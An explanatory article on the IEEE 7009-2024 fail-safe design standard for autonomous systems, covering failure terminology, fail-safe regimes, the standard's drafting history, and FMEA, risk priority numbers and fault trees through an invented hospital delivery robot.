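# IEEE 7009 and the assessment of failure modes in autonomous systems

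## Faults, failures, hazards and safe states

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents. Every such system fails sometimes, so its designers try to work out beforehand how it can fail and how each failure could affect the people around it. They then try to design it so that a failure leaves it in a harmless state. IEEE 7009-2024 is a voluntary standard for this kind of design work.

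Everyday words such as fault, error, failure and hazard have narrower meanings in this field. The distinctions matter in practice because each one marks a different point at which to intervene. Replacing a frayed cable removes a fault, while an emergency brake leaves the fault in place but may still prevent injury.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a wheeled robot to carry meals, linen and medicines between wards. The robot travels at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and brakes at 1.5 m/s². A camera films the corridor ahead, and a detector with a range of 4 m processes 10 frames a second and marks the people in them. The detector is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from training on example pictures rather than from rules a programmer wrote. If it marks a person in the path, a controller applies the brakes; otherwise the robot carries on. This basic version has no other means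 of detecting people. The hospital's corridors are the robot's operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions for which its makers intend it.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault broadly enough to cover anything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with its human operators. The definitions start from the service a system delivers, meaning its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is the event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so called because somebody has to decide which of many contributing conditions to treat as the cause.

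A fault can sit in a system for years without effect. Avizienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it and produces an error. The error may go no further if later data overwrites the wrong value or a spare component compensates for it. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern in computer hardware, where only a fraction of physical faults corrupt a stored value and only some corrupted values have an externally visible effect. Engineers add error detection and correction to reduce both fractions.

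The chain from fault to error to failure repeats at each level of a system. When a component fails, its failure counts as a fault in the larger system that contains it, and may cause an error there. The detector is a component of the robot, and the robot is one part of a hospital that also contains staff, beds and other traffic. So whether an engineer calls an event a fault or a failure depends partly on where she draws the system's boundary.

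A failure mode is the way something fails. The robot's detector could give no output because the camera cable has come loose, or give its output late because the processor has overheated. It could also give a wrong output, by missing a person who is there or reporting one who isn't. Avizienis and colleagues also separate signalled failures, in which a checking mechanism detects the loss and raises a warning, from unsignalled ones. This distinction may matter most for this robot. A dead camera is easy to signal because the frames stop arriving, but when the detector misses someone, its output is identical to its output for an empty corridor.

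Other engineers order the terms differently. The systems and software engineering vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2017) first defines "error" as a human action that produces an incorrect result, and "fault" as the manifestation of an error in software. In this order, the programmer's mistake comes first, then the bug, then the failure. But the entry for "fault" also includes a later sense, a defect that could result in an error when activated, which matches the order used by Avizienis and colleagues. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) adopts the error-first sense but acknowledges that standards use these terms inconsistently.

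The two readings describe the same events but use "error" differently, either for a mistake in someone's work or for a wrong state in the machine. The fault-first reading suits a robot somewhat better, because a cable can fray without anyone making a mistake. From here on, "error" means a wrong state inside the system.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers need terms besides failure because not every failure causes harm, and people can be hurt when nothing has failed. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under certain conditions in the system's surroundings. The hospital robot is in a hazardous state when it is moving and its controller has no record of what is in its path. This leads to harm if a person is in the path and doesn't step aside.

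Sources define harm differently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) takes much of its terminology from ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, which limits harm to physical injury and damage to health and excludes damage to property. Khlaaf's definition of a hazard also includes undesirable effects on assets and the environment. The narrower definition is enough for the robot, but if a software agent deletes a company's records without injuring anyone, only the broader definition counts the deletion as harm.

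Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and Stolte and colleagues add that risk must rise when either one does. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose output encodes bias that disproportionately harms or benefits certain groups. The output is the hazard, and its risk is a pair of grades, here "critical" for severity and "occasional" for likelihood, which means between one in a thousand and one in ten. ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". This implies a threshold below which people accept the risk, so a system can be called safe even if it has residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures. Stolte and colleagues note that this is an engineer's view and that a legal view might demand zero risk.

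Engineers can measure how often radiation upsets a chip and trace whether an upset reaches an output, but they must judge whether the result counts as a failure and how severe it is. Jenihhin and colleagues observe that, in practice, this judgement leaves reliability engineers some room to argue for a less critical classification.

Khlaaf notes that engineers assess risk from hazards rather than failures because it can be hard to determine how an individual failure relates to an accident. Khlaaf is more critical of AI developers who treat a system as safe once it does what they intend. For example, an automated car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. It can fully meet that requirement by cutting in on other traffic, so it needs a separate safety requirement that forbids crossing a lane boundary if another road user would have to brake or swerve hard.

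The robot's design can also create a hazard even when no component fails. Suppose a visitor steps out of a doorway right in front of the robot. The detector picks him up at once and the brakes work as designed, but the robot still hits him because it needs room to stop.

### One missed person

Suppose the detector's training images included very few people crouching, so its parameters respond only weakly to a crouching figure. This weakness in the parameters is the fault, and it existed before the robot reached the hospital. It stays dormant for weeks because the people in the corridors are walking or standing, and the robot detects them.

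Then a patient in a pale gown crouches to pick up a dropped slipper. As the robot approaches, she comes within the detector's range and the fault becomes active. The detector's score for the part of the image showing her falls below the threshold for reporting a person. That low score is an error, but so far it exists only inside the detector. A moment later the detector sends the controller an empty list of people. The detector has now failed. The failure mode is a wrong output, and nothing has signalled it.

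The empty list is an external fault for the controller. It causes an error there too, because the controller records the path as clear, and the robot does not brake. Stopping for people is part of the robot's function, so the robot as a whole has failed once it passes the point where it should have begun to brake. The hazard is that it is now moving toward a person its controller has no record of. She has her back to it, and no nurse is close enough to pull her aside. The robot strikes her, and the harm is the wrist she breaks when she falls.

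The sequence could have ended differently at several points. The detector processes ten frames a second, so if it misses her in one frame but detects her in the next, the new list replaces the empty one and the error disappears before the robot fails. But a gap in training doesn't come and go like a flicker of light. If she is still crouching a tenth of a second later, the next frame will be nearly the same, and the detector will most likely miss her again.

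According to a note in the *software failure* entry (2015) of Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, such a failure will recur until someone removes the fault that caused it. This broadly applies to the detector, but removing its fault probably requires new training data rather than a change to the code.

Whether the training gap counts as a fault is debatable. No part is broken, no code contradicts a requirement, and perhaps nobody specified that the detector must find crouching people. The definitions of Avizienis and colleagues cover this case, because they also count a service as having failed when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Stolte and colleagues are more restrictive. They define fault tolerance assuming a sufficient specification and a complete consideration of the technology's limitations, which is a lot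 to assume for a learned detector, and they leave the extension to other cases for future work.

### Safe states and fault tolerance

A safe state is a condition in which the risk of harm is acceptable and in which the system can remain for as long as needed. In their survey of the automotive literature, Stolte and colleagues found textbook authors who stress that a system must stay in its safe state and leave it only after a further measure, such as an external reset.

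Standing still with the brakes on is the obvious candidate for the hospital robot's safe state. That is usually safe in a wide corridor but not across the door of a resuscitation room, even though the robot itself is in the same condition in both places. Stolte and colleagues similarly argue that judging whether an automated car is safe after it pulls over to the side of the road requires considering other road users, who may have to adapt to it. They also distinguish the safe state from the "minimal risk condition", a term in driving standards for the condition a car enters when it can't complete a trip. That condition may be the best available and still carry more risk than people accept.

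Engineers are inconsistent in their use of terms for how a system responds to a fault. Some authors in the survey use "fail-operational" for a car that continues at full performance, while others use it for a car that keeps just enough function to reach a safe stop. Stolte and colleagues distinguish the cases by whether a fault is present, whether the system can still maintain a safe state, whether it still provides its function, and at what level of performance.

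In this notation, f is the combination of faults present. The operability o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. The available performance p_a(f) is the performance the system can still deliver, and the nominal performance p_nom is the performance its designers expect without faults.

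| Regime | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | no fault, o = 1, p_a ≥ p_nom | works as intended |
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1, p_a(f) ≥ p_nom | carries on at full required performance |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1, p_a(f) < p_nom | carries on safely, with less performance |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | gives up its task and goes to a safe state |
| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | cannot maintain a safe state |

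Steer-by-wire, in which electronics alone control the steering angle, supplies an example of fail-operational design. Two motors, A and B, move the same steering rack. A fault strikes motor A, and a protective mechanism forces it into a state in which it exerts no torque. If motor B alone can supply all the torque that the application requires, the steering is fail-operational for that fault. (Motor A, taken by itself, has been fail-safe: it stopped working and got out of the way.)

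The usual example of fail-degraded behaviour is the limp-home mode of a combustion engine, which lets the driver continue the trip at reduced speed.

Stolte and colleagues describe an emergency-stop function called Safe Halt as an example of fail-safe behaviour. While an automated car is driving normally, its main software also plans an emergency path. If that software can no longer keep the car safe, Safe Halt takes over, follows the path, checks for obstacles with independent sensing, and brings the car to a stop, ending the trip. ISO/IEC/IEEE give the everyday example of a traffic light that reverts to blinking red in all directions when normal operation fails.

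Avizienis and colleagues use "fail-safe" in a different sense, to describe a system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, whether or not the system stops.

Each of these labels holds only for a stated combination of faults. Car makers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, so their labels don't cover combinations of two or more. Twenty distinct faults can combine in over a million ways, and one combination that the designers haven't covered is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. Stolte and colleagues admit that nobody has yet validated their scheme in the series development of a real product, and they wonder whether engineers can practicably divide a complex system's problems into discrete faults.

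The hospital robot can be fail-safe for one fault and fail-unsafe for another, so a supplier who calls it fail-safe without naming the faults has told the hospital very little. If the camera cable comes loose, the frames stop, and a controller that checks for them can apply the brakes, which makes the robot fail-safe for that fault. It is fail-unsafe when the detector overlooks a crouching patient, because nothing triggers the brakes.

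### Safe and unreliable

Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service" and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. A system can be very reliable but not very safe, or the reverse, as Jenihhin and colleagues also note.

Suppose the hospital's engineers make the detector more sensitive. The robot now finds the crouching patient, but it also brakes for coat stands and reflections in a polished floor. These false alarms delay lunch and make the robot unreliable, but it is still safe as long as standing in the corridor is a safe state.

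If they turn the sensitivity down, the robot may deliver every meal on time for months while occasionally failing to detect a patient, with only luck or a quick nurse preventing a collision. The robot would be unsafe even though it would seem very reliable to a manager who counted only deliveries.

The two properties still affect each other. A robot that carries medicines can do harm by delivering them late. If nurses have to free a stalled robot several times a shift, they may well start to override its stops, and the false alarms then become a safety problem too.

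## What IEEE 7009 requires and how it was written

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that publishes technical standards. Its standard on fail-safe design, IEEE 7009-2024, is about 45 pages long and isn't limited to one industry. Anyone can download it through the GET Program, which provides free access to IEEE's standards on AI ethics and governance. This description is based on IEEE's public records and on documents by people who worked on the standard, not on the standard's text.

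### Scope and likely contents

IEEE (2024) describes the standard as a "practical, technical baseline" of specific methodologies and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. One such mechanism on the hospital robot is the check that applies the brakes when camera frames stop arriving.

IEEE offers the standard to developers, users and regulators as a basis for designing these mechanisms. Hospitals and regulators don't usually design them, so the standard is probably more useful to them as a list of things to ask a manufacturer to show.

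Ken Wallace, who chairs the volunteer working group that wrote IEEE 7009, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework" in a two-page guide to the group's reading, also titled *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. In IEEE standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a manufacturer that claims to conform must meet every "shall" that applies to it. A requirement can specify the result but not the method. For example, a standard could require a robot's maker to ensure a safe state whenever the camera fails, but let the maker choose between braking at once and switching to a second camera.

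IEEE's phrase "specific methodologies and tools" suggests a manual of named techniques, while Wallace's description of a framework leaves more room for choice. The standard's length supports Wallace's description, since 45 pages leave little room to teach an analysis method to makers of cars, delivery robots and software agents alike. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic equipment, has seven parts. The working group may well have referred readers to established methods such as FMEA, which lists how each part can fail, and STPA, which looks for unsafe commands. But neither IEEE's summary nor Wallace's guide mentions a particular method that the standard prescribes, or any requirements specific to learned components.

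IEEE's online library record (2024) lists 28 index terms, including "responsible stakeholder", "regulatory context", "tolerance factor", "acceptable risk", "unacceptable risk" and "residual risk". These terms would fit a standard under which a named party has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable in a given industry. But they are poor evidence of what a developer must do. IEEE provides them to help people search, and a few are odd enough ("autonomic system", "material practices") to suggest that software picked them. They don't specify who must sign off a residual risk or what records that person must keep. None of them names an analysis method or machine learning, but with only 28 terms, that is weak evidence that the standard leaves these out.

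Three of the terms, "anomalous behavior", "behavioral anomalies" and "onset of behavior", concern behaviour. If the standard starts from how a system behaves, this could help with learned components. In the case of the crouching patient, engineers could argue for a long time about whether a gap in the training pictures counts as a fault. They would agree much more easily that a robot is behaving anomalously if it keeps its speed while approaching a person.

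### The missing scale

IEEE authorised the project in 2017. The scope in the authorisation document, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), is three sentences long. The published scope repeats the first and third sentences word for word but omits the second, in which IEEE promised a way to test how safely a system fails and to certify the result "on a scale from weak to strong", with advice on improving a system that did badly.

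A hospital could have used such a scale to compare robots without understanding their software. However, a single grade is hard to define when a robot can be fail-safe for one fault and fail-unsafe for another. Suppose testers introduce the same ten faults into two robots. Robot A reaches a safe state nine times but once drives on toward a crouching patient. Robot B reaches a safe state only seven times, but all three failures come from a kind of water damage that almost never happens indoors. Robot A has the better score, yet Robot B is probably safer on a ward where people crouch every day.

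The testers could weight each fault by how often it occurs and how much harm it does. But both differ between a ward and a car park, so a robot would need a separate grade for each place.

IEEE's public records contain no explanation for the cut, which may have come late. AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue, prints the old scope with an IEEE copyright notice dated 2022, so IEEE was probably still using that wording five years into the project. The same entry lists the standard as published in July 2024. StandICT.eu, a European catalogue, also lists the standard as published but shows the old scope. A buyer who relies on either catalogue will expect a certification procedure that IEEE no longer advertises.

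A scale seems unlikely to remain in a clause or an annex of the published text, because IEEE would have had little reason to keep it while deleting the most distinctive promise from the scope.

### From proposal to publication

The project grew out of the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which IEEE launched in 2016 and which led to a series of standards numbered from 7000 upwards. IEEE puts a P, for "project", before the number of a standard in preparation, so the drafts of this one are named P7009. IEEE's Reliability Society and Computer Society sponsored the project.

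In the 2017 authorisation, IEEE justified the project by arguing that a system that keeps running after it malfunctions, whether or not somebody caused the malfunction on purpose, can harm its users and also society and the environment. This idea of harm is much broader than the one in ISO 26262, and it would cover the software agent that deletes a company's records.

IEEE wanted developers, installers and operators to have clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations" safely and consistently. Ending operations suits the hospital robot, which can usually stop where it is, better than a car with electronic steering, which is safe at motorway speed only if the steering keeps working. The published scope refers to fail-safe mechanisms, so it is unclear whether the working group also meant designs that keep operating after a fault.

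Under the first chair, Danit Gal, IEEE expected about 30 active participants, a first ballot in December 2018 and a final submission in October 2019. The ballot actually ran from November 2023 to March 2024, nearly five years late. IEEE's standards board approved the text on 20 May 2024, and IEEE published it on 5 July. The authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2021, so IEEE must have extended it.

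The ballot was "individual", meaning that people voted as experts and not on behalf of companies. IEEE lets a standard stay active for ten years before it needs revision, so the 2024 text could remain in force unchanged until 2034.

*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022), which presented the draft at a software reliability conference in October 2021, gives some idea of the working group's thinking. Gal and Wallace were among its eight authors, and Farrell was the group's secretary. The paper attributes failures to the stresses of the operating environment, wear in components, and a system's "inadequate environmental models". The last is closest to the hospital robot's problem, since its detector had learned from too few examples of crouching people.

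The paper includes two use cases, one from a highly regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated sector. A general standard serves a different purpose in each. Developers under a strict regulator must already provide a hazard analysis and test evidence, so they need a standard that fits the existing rules without duplicating work. In a sector with hardly any rules, the standard may be a developer's only instruction to plan for failure, and nobody will check whether the developer has followed it. Farrell and colleagues used the two cases as examples for a draft, so the cases don't count as trials of the finished standard.

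### The evidence base

The working group kept a formal list of published sources to help its members review the drafts. Wallace released it in August 2024 as the *7009X Evidence Base* (2024). The list contains references and links but no documents. Wallace sorted its 505 entries with a scheme that he adapted from evidence-based healthcare:

| Category | Type of information | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
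| Systems | Operational | 6 | 1% |
| Standards | Reference | 44 | 9% |
| Synopses | Summary | 20 | 4% |
| Syntheses | Systematic | 365 | 72% |
| Studies | Empirical | 70 | 14% |

A synthesis, such as a survey of methods for detecting faults, combines the findings of many separate studies. Relying on syntheses let a small group of volunteers cover a huge literature and reduced the risk that one unusual experiment would sway them. But researchers can write a synthesis only after enough studies exist, so a group that reads mainly syntheses will know less about the newest kinds of system, including agents built on language models.

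The formal list of sources behind the balloted draft had 322 entries, fewer than the final 505. The first version, in December 2022, had 263, and the list reached 322 in June 2023, in the last version before the ballot. It had grown to 467 by July 2024, when it also included sources for a planned extension of the standard. The last additions were mainly individual studies that the group had known about before it started keeping a formal list. The group's members had read more than the 322 sources listed before the ballot.

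Wallace found candidates for the list by searching his collection of roughly 2,500 works, which he had originally built to inform decisions in industry. The search terms for the 2024 standard include variants of "anomaly", "fail-safe", "monitor", "recover", "tolerable" and "learn". They also include "ALARP", short for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British principle for deciding how far to reduce a risk. "Hazard" appears only in the search terms for the extension. This omission probably matters less than it seems to because, according to Wallace, the group's literature searches could go beyond these terms and somebody reviewed each source before it went on the list.

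The list includes surveys of anomaly detection and run-time monitoring, a survey of imitation learning (in which a machine learns by copying demonstrations), and the official report on the loss of Air France flight 447. It also includes both the taxonomy by Avizienis and colleagues and the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, whose definitions of "error" conflict, so a reader can't tell from the list which definition the working group adopted.

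Wallace warns against drawing that sort of conclusion, because a source's presence on the list doesn't show that it influenced the standard, directly or indirectly. He adds that neither the list nor his guide represents an official position of IEEE or of the working group. The survey of imitation learning, for example, shows that the group had access to material on learned components, but not that it wrote a requirement about them.

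### P7009.1 and anomalous behaviour

The extension is a separate project, P7009.1, under the same working group. IEEE authorised it on 12 November 2024, although Wallace was already describing work on a first extension that August. The project's title is *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, and its subtitle narrows the subject to interventions when a system behaves anomalously.

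IEEE has not yet published P7009.1. IEEE's page for the project lists it as active, although the page for the 2024 standard shows no active projects for the group. In June 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still listed P7009.1 as a forthcoming initiative.

The 2024 standard is mainly about design, while IEEE intends P7009.1 for systems already in operation. P7009.1 will define capabilities that help these systems keep the risk of harm acceptable and give people a basis for intervening when a system behaves abnormally. IEEE expects organisations to build these capabilities into a safety management system, the responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to manage safety day to day. P7009.1 would therefore involve the hospital as well as the robot's manufacturer.

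Suppose the nurses notice that the robot has begun to pass closer to people than it did last month. It hasn't hit anyone, no alarm has sounded, and a technician finds nothing broken. To intervene, the hospital needs someone to receive the nurses' reports and someone with the authority to slow the robot down or take it off the ward. It also needs a working control for doing so and a way to report the change to the manufacturer, who may have the same detector running in fifty other hospitals.

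The case of the crouching patient is harder. Until the collision, the robot drives at its normal speed along its normal route, and its records show an empty corridor. A monitor that checked only speed and route would detect nothing unusual. Noticing the patient would take either a nurse who happened to be watching or a sensor that doesn't depend on the detector.

The hospital can at least learn from such a collision or a near miss. The P7009.1 group seems to be taking this seriously, since its search terms include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident". Others come from medicine, such as "never event", a serious mistake that proper precautions should always prevent. The sources Wallace added for the extension include many reviews of how hospitals report and analyse harm to patients. Under such a scheme, a nurse who pulled a patient out of the robot's way would file a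 report, and the manufacturer could find the gap in the training pictures before anyone was hurt.

### Use so far

There is little public evidence that anyone has used the standard. The 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues cites IEEE 7009 alongside ISO 26262 as "initial guidance" on autonomous systems. Two of the report's four organisers, Marie Farrell and Matt Luckcuck, also co-wrote the 2021 conference paper on the draft, so the citation isn't an independent endorsement. A third author of that paper, Michael Fisher, took part in the workshop behind the report.

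The report also compares the regulatory settings of 11 case studies, and IEEE 7009 doesn't appear in any of them. One project involved the sort of design that the standard is for. Its engineers wanted their underground mine-inspection drone to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as signal loss. They analysed the hazards, assessed the risks, derived safety requirements and looked for failures that depend on one another. Farrell and colleagues describe the project's regulatory setting as functional safety and mining safety, which have their own, older standards.

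The timing partly explains this. The workshop took place in June 2024, a few weeks before IEEE published the standard, so these projects had at most a draft to work from. But in the report, published two years later, Farrell and colleagues still describe existing standards as "not well-suited" to systems that adapt, learn and operate in open surroundings. They list shared terminology and templates for safety evidence as work for the next ten years and expect broad acceptance by regulators to take more than twenty.

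The robotics company MyBotShop claims to have applied the standard. Its undated project page, *Pertinent Standard*, still uses the draft number P7009 and describes shop robots that must detect their own failures and then stop, take another route or move to a safe zone. The company tests them in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and the shop, by introducing sensor malfunctions, navigation errors and sudden obstacles. The page gives no test results and cites no clause of the standard, so a reader can't check which requirements the robots meet. Taking another route also isn't strictly fail-safe behaviour, because the robot continues its task. Stolte and colleagues would class that as fail-operational or fail-degraded.

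MyBotShop also states that others have applied P7009 in other fields, but it names none of them. A more basic limitation of its own approach is that it tests only in simulation. A case study described by Farrell and colleagues shows why this matters. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that catches space debris, and tested the arm both in simulation and on a physical test rig. The limits of the real hardware affected some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

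## Finding failure modes and tracing their effects

Simulated tests such as MyBotShop's cover only the malfunctions that somebody thought to introduce. Engineers therefore look for possible failures on paper first, and three methods are common. With FMEA, they start from a system's parts and trace the effects of each failure upwards. With fault tree analysis, they start from one harmful event and work down to its causes. With STPA, they examine the commands that people and machines give for circumstances in which a command would be dangerous even if every part works.

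IEEE's public description of IEEE 7009 doesn't name any of these methods as a requirement. Leaving the choice open is not unusual. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for the US Department of Defense that requires developers to assess risks but lets them pick the technique. It mentions ISO/IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, as a guide to choosing one. NASA's software guidance is more specific. It recommends software versions of FMEA and fault tree analysis for critical functions that may have to run without help from a crew.

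### FMEA, from the parts upwards

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system in five steps. The engineer splits the system into components and writes down the function of each one. She then works out how each function can fail, why, and with what effect. Finally, she rates the risk and chooses countermeasures.

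The hospital robot's detector is meant to mark every person in the path in time for the robot to stop. To find its failure modes, an engineer can consider in turn a missing, an incorrect and a late output. For each, she records the effect on the neighbouring parts (the local effect) separately from the effect on the whole robot, and lists any existing control that prevents or catches the failure.

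| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Local effect | Effect on the robot | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Sends no frames | Loose cable | Detector has no input | Stops where it is | Controller brakes when frames stop |
| Detector | Misses a person | Too few training pictures of some postures | Empty list of people | Drives on and may hit the person | Tests on stored pictures |
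| Detector | Marks a person who isn't there | Reflection in a polished floor | False entry in the list | Stops needlessly, so lunch is late | Tests on stored pictures |
| Detector | Marks a person late | Overheated processor | Out-of-date list | Brakes late and may hit the person | None |
| Brakes | Grip weakly | Worn pads | Longer stopping distance | May hit a person | Monthly inspection |

The second row covers the crouching patient. The engineer can find this failure before any such collision has happened, just by considering an incorrect output from the detector. The cause is harder to fill in. "Some postures" is too vague to show which pictures to collect, and learned components fail for reasons she wouldn't expect from experience with cables and brake pads.

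The row for late output must specify the length of the delay before anyone can judge its effect. At 1.5 m/s, the robot takes 0.75 m to stop. If a person is standing still at the edge of the detector's 4 m range, the robot can travel 3.25 m, for about 2.2 seconds, before it must brake. It would stop in time after a half-second delay but would hit the person after a three-second delay.

An effect in one FMEA table becomes a failure mode in the table for the next level up, as Sulaman and colleagues explain. The hospital can therefore start its own table with the failure mode "the robot drives on" and trace its effects on the ward without knowing how the detector works.

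FMEA tends to miss dangerous combinations of failures, because engineers normally consider one failure at a time. Suppose a person is standing 4 m away and the detector is 1.8 seconds late. The robot travels 2.7 m in that time, which leaves 1.3 m, still enough to stop. If the detector is on time but worn pads have halved the braking force, the robot needs 1.5 m to stop and has almost the full 4 m. Either problem alone is harmless to the person, but if both occur together, the robot needs 1.5 m to stop and has only 1.3 m.

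Khlaaf objects more broadly that FMEA is unsuitable for assessing AI-based systems, although it can be used for component defects within a wider analysis. Engineers developed FMEA for hardware, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, like the detector's repeated misses of the crouching patient. An analysis that focuses on defective parts can also miss behaviour that arises only in the whole system.

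This objection seems to apply more to the rates than to the table. An engineer can look up the life of a brake pad, but not how often a detector misses crouching patients. The row is still useful without a rate, because the maker can see from it that the system should be tested for missed people. The software version of FMEA already allows for part of the difference. Sulaman and colleagues note that software often keeps running when it fails, but behaves incorrectly.

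### The risk priority number

The table for a real product can run to hundreds of rows, so engineers need to decide which to deal with first. A common way is to calculate a risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection difficulty

Engineers often score each factor from 1 to 10. Detection difficulty refers to how hard it is for existing checks, such as design reviews and tests, to catch the problem, not to how well the robot detects people.

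Suppose the robot's makers score two of the detector's failure modes like this:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a person | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Stops needlessly | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

Ranking by RPN alone would mean treating a collision with a frail patient and a late lunch as equally urgent. Such ties are common because three scores from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different products. Of those combinations, 21 come to 90, including two with a severity of 1.

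A more basic problem is that the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks doesn't measure the amount of risk. On the five-point scale that Sulaman and colleagues used, an occurrence score of 1 stands for a probability of 0.01% and a score of 4 for 10%. A failure scored 4 is therefore a thousand times as likely as one scored 1, but its RPN is only four times as high if their other scores are the same.

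Sulaman and colleagues call the RPN misleading in some cases. One of their failure modes is an attacker who impersonates a measuring device in the car. They gave it the maximum severity of 5, but its RPN was only 15 out of a possible 125 because they scored its probability as 1 and its detection difficulty as 3. A software defect that prevents the driver from switching to manual braking had the same severity but an RPN of 80. The low probability for the attack is hard to defend, since an attacker chooses when to strike, unlike a part that wears out.

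Sulaman and colleagues define their detectability scale in one direction but apply it in the other in their manual-braking example. Their definition gives a score of 5 to problems that existing checks will very probably catch. In the example, they give a score of 4 to a problem that the checks have only a 20–39% chance of catching. Under the definition, the score would be 2, and the RPN would fall from 80 to 40. The example makes more sense than the definition, because a problem that is harder to catch should rank higher.

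The usual reply to these criticisms is to rank failure modes by severity first. Sulaman and colleagues describe an extension of FMEA that does this, called failure modes and effects criticality analysis. A team can then rank failure modes of equal severity by occurrence. Another option is to keep the RPN but require action on every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, even if its RPN is low. Under either rule, the missed person would come before the needless stop.

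Defenders of the RPN can also argue that it was only ever a rough guide for planning work, and that any sensible team will look at the three scores behind it. That is good practice, but a team that studies the separate scores gains little from multiplying them. Ranking by severity first has a drawback too, because many failure modes in a heavy machine that moves among patients could cause serious injury, including some that will almost certainly never happen. The team still has to estimate how likely they are, and no ranking can determine whether the hospital should accept the remaining risk.

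The severity of 3 for a needless stop also depends on where the robot stops. It is appropriate in a wide corridor, where the robot is in nobody's way.

### Fault trees, from the harm downwards

A fault tree has a single harmful event at the top. Sulaman and colleagues describe how an engineer builds the tree by repeatedly asking what could cause each event, then connecting the event to its causes through a gate. With an AND gate, all the causes below must occur together for the event above to happen, while with an OR gate any one of them is enough.

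For the hospital robot, the top event could be "the robot hits a person in its path". This happens only if the robot doesn't stop in time and the person doesn't step aside, so an AND gate joins these two events. The robot may fail to stop because the detector misses the person, the controller fails to send the brake command, or the brakes don't work. An OR gate joins these three causes, since any one of them is enough.

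If the engineer knows the probability p of each cause, and the causes are independent, she can calculate the probability P of the event above a gate:

- AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is 1 minus the probability that none of the causes occurs. When the causes' probabilities are small, the result is close to their sum.

Suppose that, each time a person is in the robot's path, the detector misses the person with probability 0.002, the controller fails with probability 0.00001, and the brakes fail with probability 0.0001. The OR gate gives a probability of about 0.0021 that the robot fails to stop. If 5% of people don't step aside, the AND gate gives 0.0021 × 0.05, or about one collision in 9,500 encounters. A robot with 200 such encounters a day would hit someone about every seven weeks. The detector causes nearly all of these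 collisions, so better brakes would prevent few of them.

Even without probabilities, an engineer can learn from the tree by listing its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that can produce the top event. This tree has three, and each consists of one technical failure and a person who doesn't move, so the basic robot has no backup for any of its parts. A second, separate way of sensing people would give the detector a backup, because both would have to miss the person.

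The calculation depends on the two events being independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. In the case of the crouching patient, they plainly aren't independent. The detector missed her because she was crouching, and she didn't step aside because she was crouching with her back to the robot.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is with someone in that position, that the detector misses 90% of these people, and that 80% of them don't move. These encounters alone give a collision probability of 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.00072, or about one in 1,400 encounters. That is nearly seven times the total from the tree, or about one collision a week. The detector can still miss 0.2% of people overall, and 5% of people can still fail to step aside, as before. The tree's total was too low because the same people account for much of both figures.

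When the events are not independent, the engineer has to multiply the probability of one by the probability of the other *given that the first has occurred*. The second probability is much harder to obtain because she has to observe the two events together, rather than test the detector in a laboratory and separately count how many visitors step aside in a corridor.

Equipment failures can also share a cause. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft whose lithium-ion battery malfunctioned and gave off smoke. The aircraft had a system to direct smoke away from the cabin, but the malfunction also cut power to that system, so its valves couldn't move. An engineer who treated the smoke and the loss of smoke removal as independent in a fault tree would have multiplied two small probabilities and underestimated the chance of both happening together. The battery's manufacturer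 had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

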